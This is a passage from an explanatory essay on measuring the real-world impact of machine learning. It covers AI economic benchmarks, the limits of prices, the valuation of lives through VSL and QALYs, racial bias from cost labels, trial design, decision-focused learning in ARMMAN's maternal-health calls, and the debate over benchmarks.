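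Despite its name, that score isn't in dollars. GDP influenced the choice of occupations, but each has 30 tasks, so an occupation with two million workers counts as much as one with 50,000.

Mercor's APEX-Agents covers a narrower and better-paid group: investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each of its 480 tasks takes an expert about two hours, and an AI grader checks the answers against a list of required facts. The best score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page later listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but on version 1.1, so changes to the benchmark may explain some of the difference.

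Researchers disagree about which work belongs in a benchmark of economic value. In *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that tasks should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the best models profitably. Their benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading but excludes government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. Someone interested in the whole current economy and someone interested in where AI companies will make money can both claim to measure economic value while testing different work.

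METR measures tasks by how long they take people instead of by price, using the time horizons described earlier. In March 2025 the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

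The Center for AI Safety found that longer tasks aren't harder for AI in every field, so the 27-hour figure doesn't mean that AI can now do half of all jobs that take that long. In the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music.

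The price of an hour's work also varies widely. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index charged roughly $20 to $25 an hour, so a typical 29-hour project cost about $600. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more. Ranking the two tasks by length could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by price.

### What these benchmarks leave out

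Brand and Burnham expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can do whole jobs. An agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work, and never has to ask a client what they meant or find out which of a company's policies apply. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones, but in the other two benchmarks the agent gets only what it needs, or can look up the rest on the web.

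The benchmarks' names are also broader than their contents. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring because it requires talking to a client, search engine optimisation because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming because reviewers could not easily inspect it in a web browser. These reasons are sensible but unrelated to how much the work is worth. The remaining work is mostly the kind that someone can judge by looking or listening.

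Brand and Burnham draw a comparison with SWE-bench Verified, which tests a narrow part of what programmers do. If a model scored perfectly on any of these benchmarks, people in those professions would delegate more, do less of the work by hand, and spend a larger share of their time checking.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round included Claude Fable 5.2, which completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.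 Eleven tasks at one organisation are not much evidence about work in general, but they require models to gather context, which the larger benchmarks mostly don't require.

### What does a price measure?

Even if a benchmark filled these gaps and covered every kind of paid work, its score would still be in prices. A price is what one client paid, which differs from the value of the work in several ways.

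A client usually pays less than the work is worth to them. If a café owner pays $100 for a logo and would have paid up to $400, the logo has created $300 of value that the price leaves out. The price also leaves out effects on other people. An advertiser may pay $500 for a misleading video that costs the people who believe it $5,000. Most people get weather forecasts free, so "dollars earned" for a forecasting model would be close to zero, although Shrader and colleagues valued a 50% improvement in US temperature forecasts at $2.1 billion a year.

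The difference is largest when AI makes the work cheap. The prices in the Remote Labor Index come from a market in which a person had to do each project, and most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years. If an agent can do the same work for a few dollars, the next logo is no longer worth $100 to the client.

In an invented market, freelancers sell 1,000 logos a year at $100 each, and each logo takes time they could have sold for $80 elsewhere. An agent then supplies equally good logos at their production cost of $5, and clients buy 5,000 a year. Demand rises in a straight line as the price falls from $100 to $5.

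| Way of counting | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 5,000 logos at the old price of $100 | $500,000 |
| 5,000 logos at the new price of $5 | $25,000 |
| Savings to the 1,000 existing clients | $95,000 |
| Value to the 4,000 new clients, after paying $5 each | $190,000 |
| Loss to freelancers | −$20,000 |
| Net gain to everyone | $265,000 |

"Dollars earned" values the work at the old price and comes to nearly twice the real gain, while the agent's sales come to less than a tenth of it. Autoflation is a more careful measure because it counts only what existing clients save, but it assumes that people keep buying the same 1,000 logos, so it leaves out new clients. The net figure also hides a conflict, since clients gain $285,000 while freelancers lose $20,000, or much more if they can't find other work at $80.

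Prices on Upwork have already begun to change. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, which follows 49,610 freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work.

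A model's dollar score could therefore change even if its abilities stayed the same. If the designers updated their prices each year, a model that completed the same projects might earn less every time because models like it had become common. Fixed prices avoid this and let researchers compare models over time, but the total gradually stops matching what anyone would pay for the work.

Prices are still useful. When a company is deciding whether to buy a tool that does work it already pays for, the price of that work is close to the right measure of what the tool could save. Prices are a poorer measure of what the public gains, and they can't measure the value of goods that nobody sells.

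### Putting a price on lives

Health and safety are the most important of those goods, and governments have priced them for decades because they have to decide how much to spend on them. They use two main figures.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in the risk of death, added up over enough people to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate it mostly from wages. If workers earn $1,370 a year more in jobs that carry an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, then 10,000 such workers together receive an extra $13.7 million for a risk that kills one of them on average. The US Department of Transportation used the same figure for 2024. The VSL does not measure the worth of a particular person or what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

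Health services more often use a cost-per-QALY threshold, the most they will normally pay for one extra quality-adjusted life year. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, long used a range of £20,000–£30,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States. The British Treasury's guidance for other public spending values a QALY at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices.

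The two British figures differ because the Treasury's is meant to reflect what a QALY is worth to the public, while NICE's has more to do with what a limited health budget can buy. If a new drug costs £50,000 per QALY, paying for it means cancelling other care that might have produced more health. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gained about one QALY for every £13,000 it spent at the margin, which suggests that even the old range was too generous.

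The US Department of Transportation puts an even higher value on preventing a death. At NICE's new range, someone with 20 QALYs left to live would be worth £500,000 to £700,000, or $650,000 to $910,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The department's value is 15 to 21 times as high. There is no American threshold to compare it with directly, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for what it covers.

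### Tyres and operations in one unit

Wagstaff gave $10,000 a year in extra profit for a tyre business and 300 fewer unnecessary operations a year as an example of two gains that don't need a common unit. With these official figures, both can be expressed in one unit.

Assume that each operation costs the patient 0.02 QALYs in pain and recovery, about a week of healthy life, and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and that a patient who dies loses 20 QALYs. Avoiding 300 operations then saves 6 QALYs of recovery and, on average, 0.3 deaths, which is another 6 QALYs. The table leaves out the cost of the surgery itself and uses the same exchange rate:

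| Valuation | Value of 300 operations avoided | Multiple of the tyre profit |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, £25,000 per QALY | $390,000 | 39 |
| NICE, £35,000 per QALY | $546,000 | 55 |
| UK Treasury, £70,000 per QALY | $1,092,000 | 109 |
| US Department of Transportation, deaths only | $4,110,000 | 411 |

Avoiding the operations is worth far more under every valuation. The break-even point is $33 per operation, and it is hard to argue that sparing someone needless surgery is worth less than that. The assumptions here affect only the size of the difference.

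The choice of figure decides the result when the two gains are closer together. Suppose the tyre method works for a chain of 100 shops and raises profit by $1 million a year. The tyres are then worth more than the operations at both of NICE's figures, but less at the Treasury's and the Department of Transportation's. These rows differ only in the figure used.

The risk of death matters just as much. For a minor procedure with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the value at NICE's lower figure falls by half, to about $197,000, because the recovery time still counts. The Department of Transportation's valuation counts only deaths, so it drops from the highest to the lowest, at $41,100.

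The other assumptions are about who gets the money. If each operation costs $5,000, avoiding 300 of them saves the hospital $1.5 million, which is more than the tyre chain's gain under any valuation. But if surgeons use the free slots to operate on other people, the hospital's costs don't fall, and the gain is the benefit to those patients of having surgery sooner. Similarly, if the tyre chain earned its extra $1 million by taking customers from a competitor, most of it is a transfer between businesses, not a gain to society. A researcher could easily miss both problems and count the full amounts.

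### The debate over a single unit

The best argument for converting everything into money is that people make these trade-offs anyway. A hospital that refuses to spend $1 million on a system expected to save two QALYs values a QALY at less than $500,000, or at least values the two QALYs less than whatever else the money could buy. If it never calculates this figure, it may turn down that system and then spend $3 million per QALY on another.

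Such inconsistency can do great harm. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving measures in the United States and estimated that spending the same money where it saved the most lives would have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year. A common unit also makes it harder to ignore people who have no say in a decision. If a company reports only its own savings, readers may treat the harm to patients as zero because it has no figure.

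Critics object first that poorer people are willing to pay less to reduce a risk because they have less money, not because they care less about dying. Under the common assumption that the VSL rises in proportion to income, a country with a tenth of US income has a VSL of $1.37 million. Suppose one diagnostic model would prevent 10 deaths in the United States and another would prevent 50 in the poorer country. The first is worth $137 million and the second $68.5 million, so a funder that maximises dollars would choose the first, although it saves a fifth as many lives.

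A chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 assessment drew on estimates that valued deaths in rich countries far above deaths in poor ones, and representatives of developing countries protested. Within a country, governments usually avoid such differences by using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everybody. This is fairer, but the figure then no longer measures what each person would pay, which was the reason for using it.

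Distributional weights offer a more systematic answer. An analyst multiplies each person's gains by

(average income / person's income)^*η*

where *η* (eta) says how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the average income. Using US income as the average, the second model's $68.5 million becomes $685 million, which is five times the first model's value, and each death counts equally. The British Treasury's guidance uses 1.3, which gives a weight of about 20. The second model is then worth about ten times as much as the first, and a death in the poorer country counts for twice as much as one in the richer country.

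Weights also change how much Wagstaff's tyre profit is worth. With *η* at 1.3, $10,000 is worth about $1,650 if it goes to an owner with four times the average income, and about $24,600 if it goes to workers on half the average. To apply these weights, analysts need to know who gains, which machine learning studies seldom record. Choosing *η* is also a moral judgement, although anyone can see the value used and recalculate with another.

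The second objection is harder to answer with arithmetic. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that pricing health and nature to trade them off is wrong in principle, and that it presents moral choices as technical ones. People who would accept a small risk for higher pay haven't agreed to let someone else impose the same risk on them for profit. Some goods, such as a fair trial or freedom from surveillance, seem to change when they have a price. If an analyst asked people what they would pay to keep their right to vote, many would reasonably refuse to answer.

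QALYs raise a related problem even before anyone converts them into money. If people value a year with a certain disability at 0.7 of a year in full health, keeping someone with that disability alive for ten years counts as 7 QALYs, against 10 for someone in full health. Disability groups have opposed the measure for this reason, and the concern helped put the ban on thresholds into the Affordable Care Act.

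These objections apply more to relying on a single total than to counting. Researchers can report dollars, deaths, operations and hours separately and leave the conversion to decision-makers. If one method is better on every measure, no conversion is necessary. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether decision-makers value an outcome above or below its break-even price, as it did for the clinic's two models.

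Suppose method P saves $50,000 a year and avoids 300 unnecessary operations, while method Q saves $400,000 and avoids 250. Q saves $350,000 more and P avoids 50 more operations, so P is better if avoiding an unnecessary operation is worth more than $7,000. In the example with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, that value is $1,300 to $1,820 using NICE's figures and $3,640 using the Treasury's, all of which favour Q. The Department of Transportation's figure gives $13,700, which favours P. If a paper reported only a total in dollars, its choice of valuation would determine which method looked better, and readers would have no way to tell.

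## How does an impact measure change the data, the experiment and the training objective?

According to Wagstaff, impact measures would also guide "how we select data sets, structure experiments, and define objective functions". An objective function is the quantity that training is designed to maximize or minimize. Researchers who wait until the end to calculate impact in dollars or lives may find that their data don't include costs, their trial is too small to detect a worthwhile gain, and their model was trained to avoid the wrong kind of error.

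### What the data need to include

A typical benchmark record contains features and the right answer, which is enough to calculate accuracy. To work out what a model is worth, researchers also need to know what someone did about each case, what happened afterwards, what the case cost, and how common the condition is where people will use the model.

The base rate in the training data matters even if the model is well trained. Suppose half of the people in the clinic's training data are ill, but only 5% of the people it screens are. Someone the model scores at 4.8% then has a real risk of about 0.3%. If the clinic kept its usual threshold of 4.8%, it would flag a great many healthy people. If it knows the real base rate, it can correct for this by raising the threshold for this model to about 49%.

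Records of actions matter because a successful action makes the risk that prompted it look lower than it was. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk surgical patients would return to hospital without follow-up visits from a nurse, and the visits prevent 10 of those readmissions. The records show only 30 readmissions, so a model trained on them without data on the visits would estimate such patients' risk at 30% instead of 40%. A hospital that relied on it might stop the visits.

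ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, runs mMitra, a programme that sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months, so health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. ARMMAN records who got a call each week and who listened afterwards, which is the right kind of data for measuring the impact of calls. In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) trained models on five weeks of these records for 19,944 women. But only 3% of the recorded week-to-week changes followed a call, so the models had little evidence about what calls achieve. An organisation in this position could learn more by calling some women at random.

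### When dollars are the wrong target

Data that include costs can still mislead if the cost measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. It predicts how much each patient's care will cost. Sicker people usually need more care, but because Black patients have less access to care, less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients.

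Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and receives $9,000 of care a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000. A perfect forecast of spending would rank the first patient above the second, and a more accurate model would only produce this ranking more reliably.

The researchers compared the algorithm's risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted costs equally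 well for both groups, so comparing its accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only 12% of the sample, so an auditor who compared that figure with the original 17.7% might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

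They also tried changing the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. The manufacturer had confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. They measured the bias as the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with white patients with the same risk score. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, according to HealthExec (Chicago Booth gives 86%). The separate 46.5% figure came from swapping patients, which did not require a new model.

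Researchers can compare labels before they train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of three labels, total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, on only 1,024 patients. These were 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that centre, but other algorithms that predict costs may behave differently. Nobody followed the patients to see whether choosing different people made anyone healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it measures how ill patients are, not how much they would benefit from extra help.

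### Designing the experiment around the decision

To find out whether a new model is worth adopting, researchers have to test it against current practice and decide in advance how large a gain would matter.

The choice of comparison affects what a trial can show. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which ARMMAN divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. One group got no calls from health workers, which was the current practice. Health workers called women in the second group in rotation, and in the third they called the women a model predicted would benefit most. Listening fell 32% less in the model's group than in the group that got no calls (p = 0.044). It fell only 5.2% less in the rotation group, which was not a significant difference. Without the rotation group, the researchers could not have separated the value of choosing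 well from the value of phoning at all. The evidence for a difference between the model and rotation was weaker (p = 0.098).

The smallest gain that matters can often be calculated from the cost of the new system. Suppose a travel site has 50 million visitors a year, 10% of them book, and it earns $20 per booking. A new model would cost $300,000 a year more to run than the current one. To pay for itself, it has to bring in 15,000 extra bookings a year, which would raise the booking rate from 10% to 10.03%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small, the site would need about 15.7 million visitors in each of two groups, or more than seven months of traffic. If the site chose the smallest gain that matters after seeing the result, it could choose one that the new model happened to meet.

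Testing only the cases where the old and new models disagree, as Booking.com does, makes the trial much smaller. For a new model and the current one, the design works like this:

1. Randomly assign each visitor to the current model or the new one.
2. Work out what both models would do for each visitor, whichever group the visitor is in.
3. Leave out visitors for whom the two models would do the same thing.
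4. Compare the booking rates of the remaining visitors.
5. Multiply the difference by the share of visitors who remain, to get the effect on the whole site.

The comparison is still fair after step 3 because the models disagree about the same kinds of visitor in both groups. If they disagree about 15% of visitors and those visitors also book 10% of the time, the 15,000 extra bookings must come from 7.5 million people. Their booking rate must rise to 10.2%, which is much easier to detect than a rise to 10.03%. The trial needs about 356,000 of these visitors in each group, which would take 4.8 million visitors in total, or about five weeks of traffic.

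This works only if the model a visitor has already seen doesn't affect whether the two models later disagree about that visitor, and if the site can run both models for everyone. Machine Learning at Scale explains that when there are two candidates to replace the current model, each gets its own group, and a control group keeps the current model.

Booking.com uses similar restrictions when it introduces a model for the first time. According to *150 successful machine learning models*, it first limits the trial to visitors for whom the model has the data it needs, then to those who would see something different because of the model's output. It can also add a group for which the site runs the model but shows no change. Comparing this group with visitors who see the change gives the value of the predictions, and comparing it with visitors for whom no model runs gives the effect of the delay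 caused by running the model.

### Putting costs into training

Training usually treats every error as equally bad. Cost-sensitive learning instead weights each error by the harm it does. If a model's probabilities are accurate, moving the decision threshold is enough to account for these differences, as explained earlier. But a model with limited data or a simple form cannot be accurate about everyone, and the weights affect which people it is less accurate about.

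Suppose a simple model can choose between only two rules for flagging people in the clinic's training data. The first misses nobody who is ill and raises 10 false alarms. The second misses one ill person and raises two false alarms. Ordinary training would choose the second rule because it makes three errors instead of 10. At the clinic's prices of $10,000 for a miss and $500 for a false alarm, the second rule costs $11,000 and the first costs $5,000. If training counts each miss as 20 errors, the first rule has 10 errors and the second has 22, so training chooses the first.

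The weights can also vary from case to case. A bank could weight each fraudulent card payment by its amount, so that missing a $5,000 fraud counts 100 times as much as missing a $50 one. It can do this only if its training data include the amounts.

Cost-sensitive learning is suitable when the cost of an error on one case doesn't depend on the predictions for other cases. In many decisions, an error in one prediction may be harmless or harmful depending on the others. For example, a driver chooses a route by comparing several predicted travel costs, and ARMMAN has to choose a few hundred women from thousands.

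### Training for the decision itself

Suppose route A really costs 10 and route B costs 12. Two predictors estimate these costs, and a driver takes whichever route looks cheaper. Regret is the cost of the chosen route minus the cost of the best one:

| | Route A | Route B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 12 | | | |
| First predictor | 11.5 | 11 | 1.625 | B | 2 |
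| Second predictor | 14 | 18 | 26 | A | 0 |

The first predictor's errors are 1.5 and −1, so its mean squared error is (2.25 + 1)/2, or 1.625. The second's errors are 4 and 6, so its mean squared error is (16 + 36)/2, or 26. That is 16 times as large, but the driver who uses the second predictor takes the best route, while the driver who uses the first pays 2 more than necessary. The choice of route depends only on the order of the two predictions.

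In decision-focused learning, researchers train a model on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed using regret as the training loss and called it the SPO loss. It applies to choosing the best option when costs are uncertain, such as the shortest path through a network or a portfolio of investments.

Regret is hard to train on because training programs usually adjust a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. If the first predictor lowers its estimate for route A from 11.5 to 11.4, the driver still chooses B and the regret is still 2, so the program has no signal that the step was in the right direction. When the estimate falls below 11, the regret suddenly drops to 0. Regret is therefore neither continuous nor convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps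 going downhill will reach the lowest point.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a surrogate, an easier loss that stands in for regret during training. It is called SPO+ and is convex. In the example, where A is really cheaper by 2, it simplifies to

SPO+ = max(0, 2 − 2*d*)

where *d* is the predicted cost of B minus the predicted cost of A. For the first predictor, *d* is −0.5 and the loss is 3. If the estimate for A falls from 11.5 to 11.4, the loss falls to 2.8, so the program can now tell that this is an improvement. For the second predictor, *d* is 4 and the loss is 0. The surrogate is never lower than the regret, and it keeps pushing until the predictor makes A cheaper by at least 1, which gives the decision a small safety margin.

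Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, under mild conditions, minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret when data are unlimited and the predictor can take any form. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) bounds how well training with SPO+ works when data are limited. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) develops a version that allows for uncertainty in the costs, and gives conditions that must hold for it to do better than the original on average.

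In experiments on shortest paths and portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that decision-focused learning helped most when the prediction model was misspecified, meaning that its form could not match the real relationship, like a straight line fitted to a curve. Perfect predictions lead to the best decision however the model was trained. Decision-focused learning changes which errors an imperfect model makes, so it helps less as predictions approach perfection.

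### Choosing whom to call in India

ARMMAN's programme provided the first large field test of decision-focused learning. From April 2022, the organisation used the SAHELI system to choose which women its health workers should call each week, and it has reached more than 350,000 mothers.

SAHELI treats each woman as either listening or not listening in a given week, where listening means hearing more than 30 seconds of at least one message. A model predicts the probability that she will listen next week in four cases, depending on whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call. The system uses these probabilities to calculate a priority score called the Whittle index, which measures the long-run benefit of calling her. A woman whose chance of listening rises from 90% to 92% with a call gets a low score, while one whose chance rises from 10% to 40% gets a high score. Health workers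 call the women with the highest scores, so calls go to those expected to benefit most rather than those most likely to drop out.

The original version first trained the model to predict the probabilities as accurately as possible, then calculated the scores. The decision-focused version uses the same kind of neural network but trains it to maximise listening. For each set of predictions, the training procedure works out which women would get calls and uses past records to estimate how much listening would result. It smooths the calculation so that training can proceed in small steps.

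Verma and colleagues randomly divided 9,000 women into three equal groups, all of which got the recorded messages. For six weeks, health workers also called 300 women a week in each of two groups, using the two-stage model to choose whom to call in one group and the decision-focused model in the other. The third group got no calls from health workers. The researchers followed the women for ten weeks in total and counted engagement drops, adding one for each week in which a woman who was listening at the start didn't listen.

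| | Two-stage model | Decision-focused model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, out of 1,765 without calls | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| p-value against no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Calls per drop prevented | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Average error in predicted probabilities, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| The same, for the women most worth calling | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the top-ranked women who were really most worth calling | 22% | 41% |

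The decision-focused model's predictions were less accurate overall, so a researcher who chose by accuracy would have kept the two-stage model. But the decision-focused model was slightly more accurate about the women who mattered for the decision, and nearly twice as good at picking them out. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) found the same pattern in earlier tests on stored and simulated data, where the two-stage model had the smallest prediction error but led to worse decisions. Decision-focused learning had a larger advantage when there was less data.

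The trial is good evidence that calls chosen by the decision-focused model helped, but weaker evidence that this model was better than the other one. Its calls had a significant effect and the other model's did not, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of 0.1 to 0.15 for the difference between the two effects. The researchers did find significantly larger changes in listening after calls chosen by the decision-focused model. But each model chose different women, and some who had stopped listening might have started again without a call.

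*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the trial with a method similar to Booking.com's. It compared the women whom health workers called with the women in the control group whom the model would have chosen, and left out everyone else. In simulations, this usually cut the width of the confidence intervals by more than half, and the older method sometimes needed groups ten times larger to be as precise.

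In the real trial, the confidence interval for the ten-week effect of the decision-focused model's calls began at about zero, and the interval for the two-stage model's calls included zero. But the decision-focused model's calls in the first weeks had a large, significant benefit, and so did the two-stage model's after the researchers adjusted for differences between the women. Health workers eventually called 60% of the women in each group, and calls further down a priority list tend to achieve less.

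More listening may not mean better health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, ran a trial with 34,453 women to test whether calls chosen by the decision-focused model changed what mothers knew and did. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in asked 23 questions about three months after the birth. The researchers highlighted three results from the first two of the trial's three cohorts:

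| | Control | Chosen for calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron pills | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Scored correct on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, but the p-value for iron is above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. With 23 questions, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and a strict correction for this would require a p-value of about 0.002. They found no significant difference in the third cohort and attribute this to higher listening rates in both of its groups.

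The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. Interviewers counted an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who accurately remembered a weight of 2.3 kg would have scored zero. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew their baby's weight.

The survey's comparison was also uneven. It included women in the intervention group only if they had answered the health worker's call, but the control group had no such call to answer. The researchers matched women by priority score, which may not fully correct for this difference, since people who answer calls may differ from those who don't. The calls may well have led some mothers to keep taking their pills, but the trial doesn't firmly establish this, and taking pills is not itself a health outcome.

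### Letting people say what accuracy is worth to them

Cost-sensitive and decision-focused learning assume that the developer knows the value of each outcome. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) considers cases where only users know how much a correct prediction is worth to them. It defines welfare as the average value users get from correct predictions, which equals accuracy if everyone values a correct prediction equally.

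If the developer asked people how much a correct prediction is worth to them, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher value gives a person's case more weight in training. Sadi and colleagues therefore propose an auction. Each person in the training data submits a bid, and the program uses the bids as weights. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the smallest bid that would still have secured it.

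Under this rule, people do best by bidding what a correct prediction is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $5 to someone. If a bid of $3 would be enough, they pay $3 whether they bid $5 or $50, so exaggerating gains nothing. If it would take $8, they could win by bidding $10, but they would pay $8 for something worth $5. The researchers prove that, for many common training methods, giving a case more weight never turns a correct prediction for it into a wrong one, and the rule depends on this result.

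Few people have to pay, and nobody pays after training ends. Most would get a correct prediction even if they bid nothing, and only those close to the model's decision boundary can change the result by bidding. For a large class of linear models, Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however large the training set is. With nearest-neighbour classification, payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

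One experiment used an income-prediction task on American census data to test how welfare and accuracy trade off. When people's values were based on their working hours, training for welfare raised it by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When the values depended on the correct answer, welfare rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by up to 21%. The values were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would bid. Bids in money would also favour richer people, as other measures of willingness to pay do.

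### Does a model tuned to one decision transfer?

A model trained for one decision may be poor at others. In the route example, the second predictor's estimates of 14 and 18 lead the driver to the best route but would be useless for planning a fuel budget. Even a small change to the decision can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a ferry opens with a fixed fare of 13. The second predictor makes the ferry look cheaper than either road, so the driver takes it and pays 3 more than necessary. The first predictor still sends the driver along route B, with a regret of 2, so it now does better than the second.

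Verma and colleagues simulated a milder change by training decision-focused models for weekly budgets of between 2 and 80 calls and then using them all with a budget of 20. The loss in performance was modest, at up to 6%, but only the number of calls had changed. If ARMMAN used the same model to forecast how many women would listen next month, it would rely on probabilities that were less accurate than the two-stage model's.

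The objection is therefore strong for models that serve many purposes. Booking.com has several of these, such as one that estimates how flexible a traveller is about the destination, which teams can use in different products. Nobody can train such a model for every decision it might inform, so general accuracy and reliable probabilities are sensible goals for it. The same applies when researchers publish a model without knowing who will use it.

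Decision-focused training is most useful when an organisation makes the same decision repeatedly, has limited data and can retrain the model when the decision changes. ARMMAN met the first two conditions because it made the same choice every week and had few records of past calls. In Verma and colleagues' simulations, the advantage of decision-focused training was largest with the fewest records and shrank as they added more, so an organisation with plenty of data may prefer an accurate general model that it can reuse.

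Developers can also compromise between accuracy and welfare. Sadi and colleagues weighted each case by (1 − *α*) + *αv*, where *v* is the case's value to the user and *α* ranges from 0 (ordinary accuracy) to 1 (welfare). When they based the values on working hours, intermediate settings of *α* achieved much of the gain in welfare with little loss of accuracy. An organisation could choose *α* in the same way for its own costs, then check the model on each decision it expects to make.

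## Should machine learning research be judged by its impact?

Most researchers who publish a new learning method will never run a trial like those in Sweden, Kenya and India. Some people defend this as a sensible division of labour, while others think it explains why so much of the research goes unused. Both sides want machine learning to be useful in the end, but they disagree about what conferences, journals and universities should ask of researchers.

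### The case for benchmarks

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that machine learning has advanced quickly because its researchers share three things: data, code and scored challenges. Someone who hears about a new result can download everything behind it, rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and post a new score. Other researchers see the score and try to beat it. Donoho says that progress is noticeably slower in fields where one of the three is missing:

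| Missing | What researchers lack | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Scored challenges | A defined task to improve on | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | The means to build on one another's methods | The $1 million Netflix Prize |
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on patients |

Donoho also points out that challenges brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition up to human level before deep learning. This makes it less likely that one lucky invention explains the progress. But we can't tell from history how much of the progress came from sharing, because other things changed too. Donoho acknowledges that computing power and investment grew enormously over the same period. Clinical research may also be slower because medical records are private and mistakes can injure people.

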